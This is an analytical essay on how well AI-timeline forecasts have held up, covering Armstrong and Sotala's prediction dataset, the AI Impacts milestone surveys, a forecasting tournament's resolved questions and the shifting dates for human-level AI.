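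Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year by which the forecaster thought AI was 50% likely, if they gave one. When someone had predicted only partial AI, or only superintelligence, he used that date unchanged, because the collection had about equal numbers of the two. For phrases such as "during this century", he read the original text and used his judgement.

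The dates in the 95 predictions often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction, made in 34 of them, was that AI was 16 to 25 years away. The usual explanation is that a date at that distance makes the forecaster's work sound relevant, but nobody can prove the forecast wrong during the forecaster's current career.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012. Human-level AI did not exist, so every prediction that had come due had failed, and the count can't separate careless forecasters from careful ones who had given even odds of AI arriving by their date. Armstrong and Sotala thought it telling that the failed predictions had clustered around the same number of years ahead as the others. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 42 years ahead. Failed predictions will therefore lean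 towards short waits however good or bad the forecasters were. Whether a twenty-year prediction had failed by 2012 also depended only on when it was made.

The study's best-known finding, that experts' dates were indistinguishable from everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The 62 supposed experts were predictions labelled "expert authority", a label for how a prediction had been justified. Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong supplied a new breakdown for AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*

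| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in 75 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, and people working on AGI are the most optimistic, as in Müller and Bostrom's poll. Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse", and the table can't show which group is more accurate.

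The error is still being repeated after its correction. Sarma and colleagues quote the original finding in their 2026 review of AGI forecasting, ten years after Grace's post. Language models drafted most of that review, and the human researchers checked every citation, but this wouldn't have caught the error because the quotation is accurate.

Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason to expect bad predictions. Research on expertise finds that people judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right. Predicting when AGI will arrive is a one-off task, and most forecasters never get feedback. They can partly make up for this by breaking the problem into parts and making interim predictions that others can check. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five well-known cases,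 including the plans for the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. They concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement.

### Whether people predict AI just in time for themselves

Some people also suspect that forecasters predict advanced AI within their own lifetimes because they hope it will save them from death. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, once listed people who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. Each had apparently predicted this would happen around the time they turned seventy. The writer Kevin Kelly later turned this into the "Maes–Garreau law", according to which people predict that exciting technologies will arrive at the latest date they could still live to see.

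Armstrong and Sotala tested the claim that forecasters tend to predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live, and only 12 put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. A looser version of the claim is that people expect AI within their lifetimes. Sotala counted 65 predictions, assuming that people live to 80, and found that 31 put AI before the forecaster's death and 34 put it after.

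AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* also reports the correlation, in the same collection, between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI. If everyone expected AI in the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would predict it in fifty years and a 70-year-old in ten, and the correlation would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

Maes may still have been right about the people on her list. Copying a mind might save its owner from death, which human-level AI wouldn't obviously do, so wishful thinking could have a stronger effect on forecasts of mind copying. Nobody can check her claim because her data no longer exist.

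### Thirty-two milestones

The AI Impacts surveys also asked researchers about 32 narrower milestones, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to score the forecasts. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the researchers' median dates with what had happened by June 2023.

The 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 did well. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023 and to play poker at championship level in 2019, and were right about both. By Alexander's count, six milestones came before their median dates and six after. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. AI had not yet beaten the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, which they had been confident it would do by then.

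The researchers who answered the same questions in 2022 did very badly. Nine of the 32 milestones had happened by June 2023, all earlier than the median 2022 forecast. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, the researchers expected AI to win at poker in 2027, although it had done so in 2019. ChatGPT met five of the milestones about three months after the survey, when the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. Those five errors can't be explained by respondents assuming that a survey wouldn't ask about things AI could already do.

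Researchers probably tend to give a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. That is more likely than the field becoming so much worse at forecasting in six years. In Alexander's table, 15 of the 32 median dates from 2016 are exactly ten years away. In the 2022 figures, 16 are exactly five years away and another six exactly ten. If researchers said "about six years" both times and the event happened in 2023, their 2016 forecast would be off by one year and their 2022 forecast by five.

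The truth lies somewhere between fixed dates and fixed distances. Over the six years, the typical milestone's date moved three years later.

The researchers also predicted poorly which tasks AI would manage first. In 2022, the correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. They again expected *Angry Birds* soonest.

The score for 2016 depends on some close calls. Alexander's 2016 table lists two milestones as met well before their median date of 2026, but his 2022 table lists them as unmet. One was transcribing speech as well as a person, and the other was turning a video into a 3D scene and filming it from a new angle. His count of late milestones also looks low, since the years in his own table show five that were still unmet after their dates and two that were met a year late.

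| Treatment of the two disputed milestones | 2016 researchers | 2022 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Both have happened | 6 early, at least 7 late | 11 early, none late |
| Neither has happened | 4 early, at least 7 late | 9 early, none late |

The 2016 group shows no clear bias in the top row but was somewhat too optimistic in the bottom row. The 2022 group looks much too pessimistic in both rows.

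The end of 2026 will be a larger test, because the median forecast made in 2016 for 15 of the milestones was 2026. If those medians were accurate, seven or eight of the 15 should have happened by then. Six had happened by mid-2023, or four excluding the two disputed ones. Some of the rest will require subjective judgment, such as writing a song nobody could tell from one by Taylor Swift, while others, such as assembling any Lego set, are easier to verify.

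The most distant milestones may be the best guide to how researchers handle a question like HLMI, and there the 2016 group changed its mind most:

| Milestone | 50% year in 2016 | 50% year in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students | 2051 | 2027 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | 2032 |

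AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, in July 2025. The forecast of 2051 for the Putnam now looks decades too late. The group that made it was nearly right about essays and poker, but evidently could be very wrong about harder tasks further in the future.

### The Olympiad and other resolved questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, provides a cleaner record, since the organisers had written down how each question would be settled. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had an answer. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament gives the results, including four on AI performance:

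| What AI achieved | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

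In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' median forecast for when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI reached that level in 2025.

One way to compare the groups is to divide the probability one gave to each outcome by the probability the other gave. For the Olympiad, this favours the experts by 8.6% to 2.3%, or 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, which would be strong evidence if the results were independent. But all four probably reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one result alone.

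The experts may also have done better on AI simply because they expect more from technology. On climate questions, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

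AI models may have scored higher than forecast on the written tests partly because they had seen the questions in training. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option in MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen that test's questions. Prior exposure is a less likely explanation for the Olympiad result, because the contest uses new problems every year.

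Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule. This mildly supports methods that extend trends. The support would be stronger if fewer of the questions had been about unlikely events or slowly changing quantities, which simple rules predict well.

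The organisers had hoped to use these scores to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. But the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. So the 38 answers don't help us choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI and the experts' 3%.

The institute's newer panel may be underestimating AI in the same way. In April and May 2026, it forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median implied growth of only about 10% over the rest of the year.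 If the task length doubled every four months, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of the year.

On Metaculus, AI also seems harder to predict than other subjects. Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, that compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened. The forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points across all questions and by 0.88 on the AI ones. The site may just have chosen harder questions about AI.

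### AI 2027 against events

Most of these forecasters underestimated AI progress, but *AI 2027* overestimated it, at least at first. Its authors graded the scenario themselves and found that events had moved more slowly than it predicted.

If progress stays slower than *AI 2027* assumes, the scenario's date for superintelligence moves back in proportion. The scenario was published in April 2025 and reaches superintelligence in late 2027, about 32 months later. At two-thirds of that pace, the 32 months would become 48, and superintelligence would arrive in spring 2029.

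However, there is little reason to expect the pace to stay constant. In the scenario, most of the acceleration comes once AI does much of the research, so a lag in the early months is a poor test of whether that acceleration will happen. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is more direct evidence, and it supports the scenario's prediction of acceleration.

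The authors chose what to grade and how, which would be more worrying if the result had favored them. Most of them should also have expected a lag, because the scenario was already faster than the group's medians when it came out. A specific story is useful for this kind of check because its authors have to make many small claims that can be tested within months. But a story can miss most of its dates and still be right about what eventually happens.

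### How far the dates have moved

Subtracting the year of each AI Impacts survey from its 50% year for HLMI shows how far away the researchers thought it was:

| Survey | 50% year for HLMI | Years to go | Years to go if the 2016 date had held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 39 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 38 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 37 |

In these surveys, the predicted wait for AI fell by 27 years over an eight-year period, contrary to the old joke that AI is always thirty years away. The last two figures are between 15 and 25 years, a common range in Armstrong and Sotala's collection, but that doesn't make them wrong.

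The researchers' HLMI date moved by only one year up to 2022, but this is weak evidence that they forecast well. They had failed to notice that AI could already win at poker, so they may not have been following the field closely. Other forecasts have been less steady. The surveys' date for full automation of labour moved by decades in both directions, and by 2023 the Metaculus date for weakly general AI had moved about twenty years earlier, then about fifteen years later, then earlier again.

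A jump of thirteen years in the HLMI date sounds like a collapse of confidence, but the change in probability behind it was small. In 2022, the researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060. The 2023 curve reaches 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, so on a straight line between those points its value for 2060 is

50% + 30% × (13 ÷ 63) ≈ 56%

The real curve probably bends slightly above that line, which would make the figure somewhat higher. Still, a change of about six percentage points was enough to move the headline year from 2060 to 2047. The next move, to 2042, also came from a fairly small change in probability. The 2023 curve gives about 41% for 2042, and a year later the researchers gave 50%.

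The surveys' stated uncertainty is wide enough to allow for such changes. A group that gives a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance only by 2110 is admitting that it knows very little, so it is unsurprising when new evidence shifts its middle year by a decade. These shifts discredit the middle year when it is quoted without the range, as it is in headlines. For the more specific milestones, however, the ranges researchers gave in 2022 were too narrow.

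The HLMI date has moved earlier all three times, which is weak evidence that forecasters react too slowly. Forecasters who can tell that next year's probability will be higher should raise it now, so a predictable drift suggests a slow reaction. But if each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

### What nobody has been able to test

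Sarma and colleagues rate how robust various signals about AGI are. They give a high rating to trends in computing power, to investment and to the general shift towards earlier dates, a medium rating to continued gains from larger models, and a low rating to any specific year. The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurate it is.

The high rating for the shift towards earlier dates seems generous. Sarma and colleagues argue that surveys, prediction platforms and compute models have independently moved the same way, but the people behind them saw the same product launches and read each other's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social circles, which can lead them into the same errors.

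The review is more convincing about the gaps in the research. Individuals or small teams built the influential models, and no one has systematically tried to reproduce their results or challenge their assumptions, as other scientists would with a climate model. There is also no evidence on how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the technology relative to superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

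The tests used to track progress also stop being useful quickly. The best scores on MMLU rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023, close to the level of human experts, and after that the leading models' scores were too similar to separate them. Some tests have ties to the companies whose models they measure. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its new model's score. Even when such a test clearly settles whether a forecast was right, people can still disagree about what AI can do.

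No modern AI forecast is old enough to be checked over twenty years. The first AI Impacts survey will be twenty years old in 2036, the two Metaculus questions about AGI in 2040, and the persuasion tournament in 2042. Some of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected were wrong after twenty years, but Sarma and colleagues point out that most were informal and had vaguely defined targets. So nobody has yet tested whether superforecasters keep any advantage over twenty years, or whether averaging many guesses helps as much as it does over three.

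Even the arrival of AGI would be limited evidence of who forecasts well, because it happens only once. Suppose Fatima gives it a 50% chance by 2047 and George gives it 25%. If it arrives by then, the evidence favours Fatima by two to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours George by three to two (75% to 50%). Either result could easily be luck. Testing whether events that forecasters give a 50% chance happen half the time takes dozens of long-range questions, preferably about technologies that don't all depend on the same advance.

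Forecasts of losing control of AI are even harder to score. If someone gives it a 5% chance of happening this century and it doesn't happen, that won't show they were right, because someone who said 0.1% or 30% could claim the same success.

The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. For one of them, the experts gave a 9% chance, and the superforecasters a 1% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.
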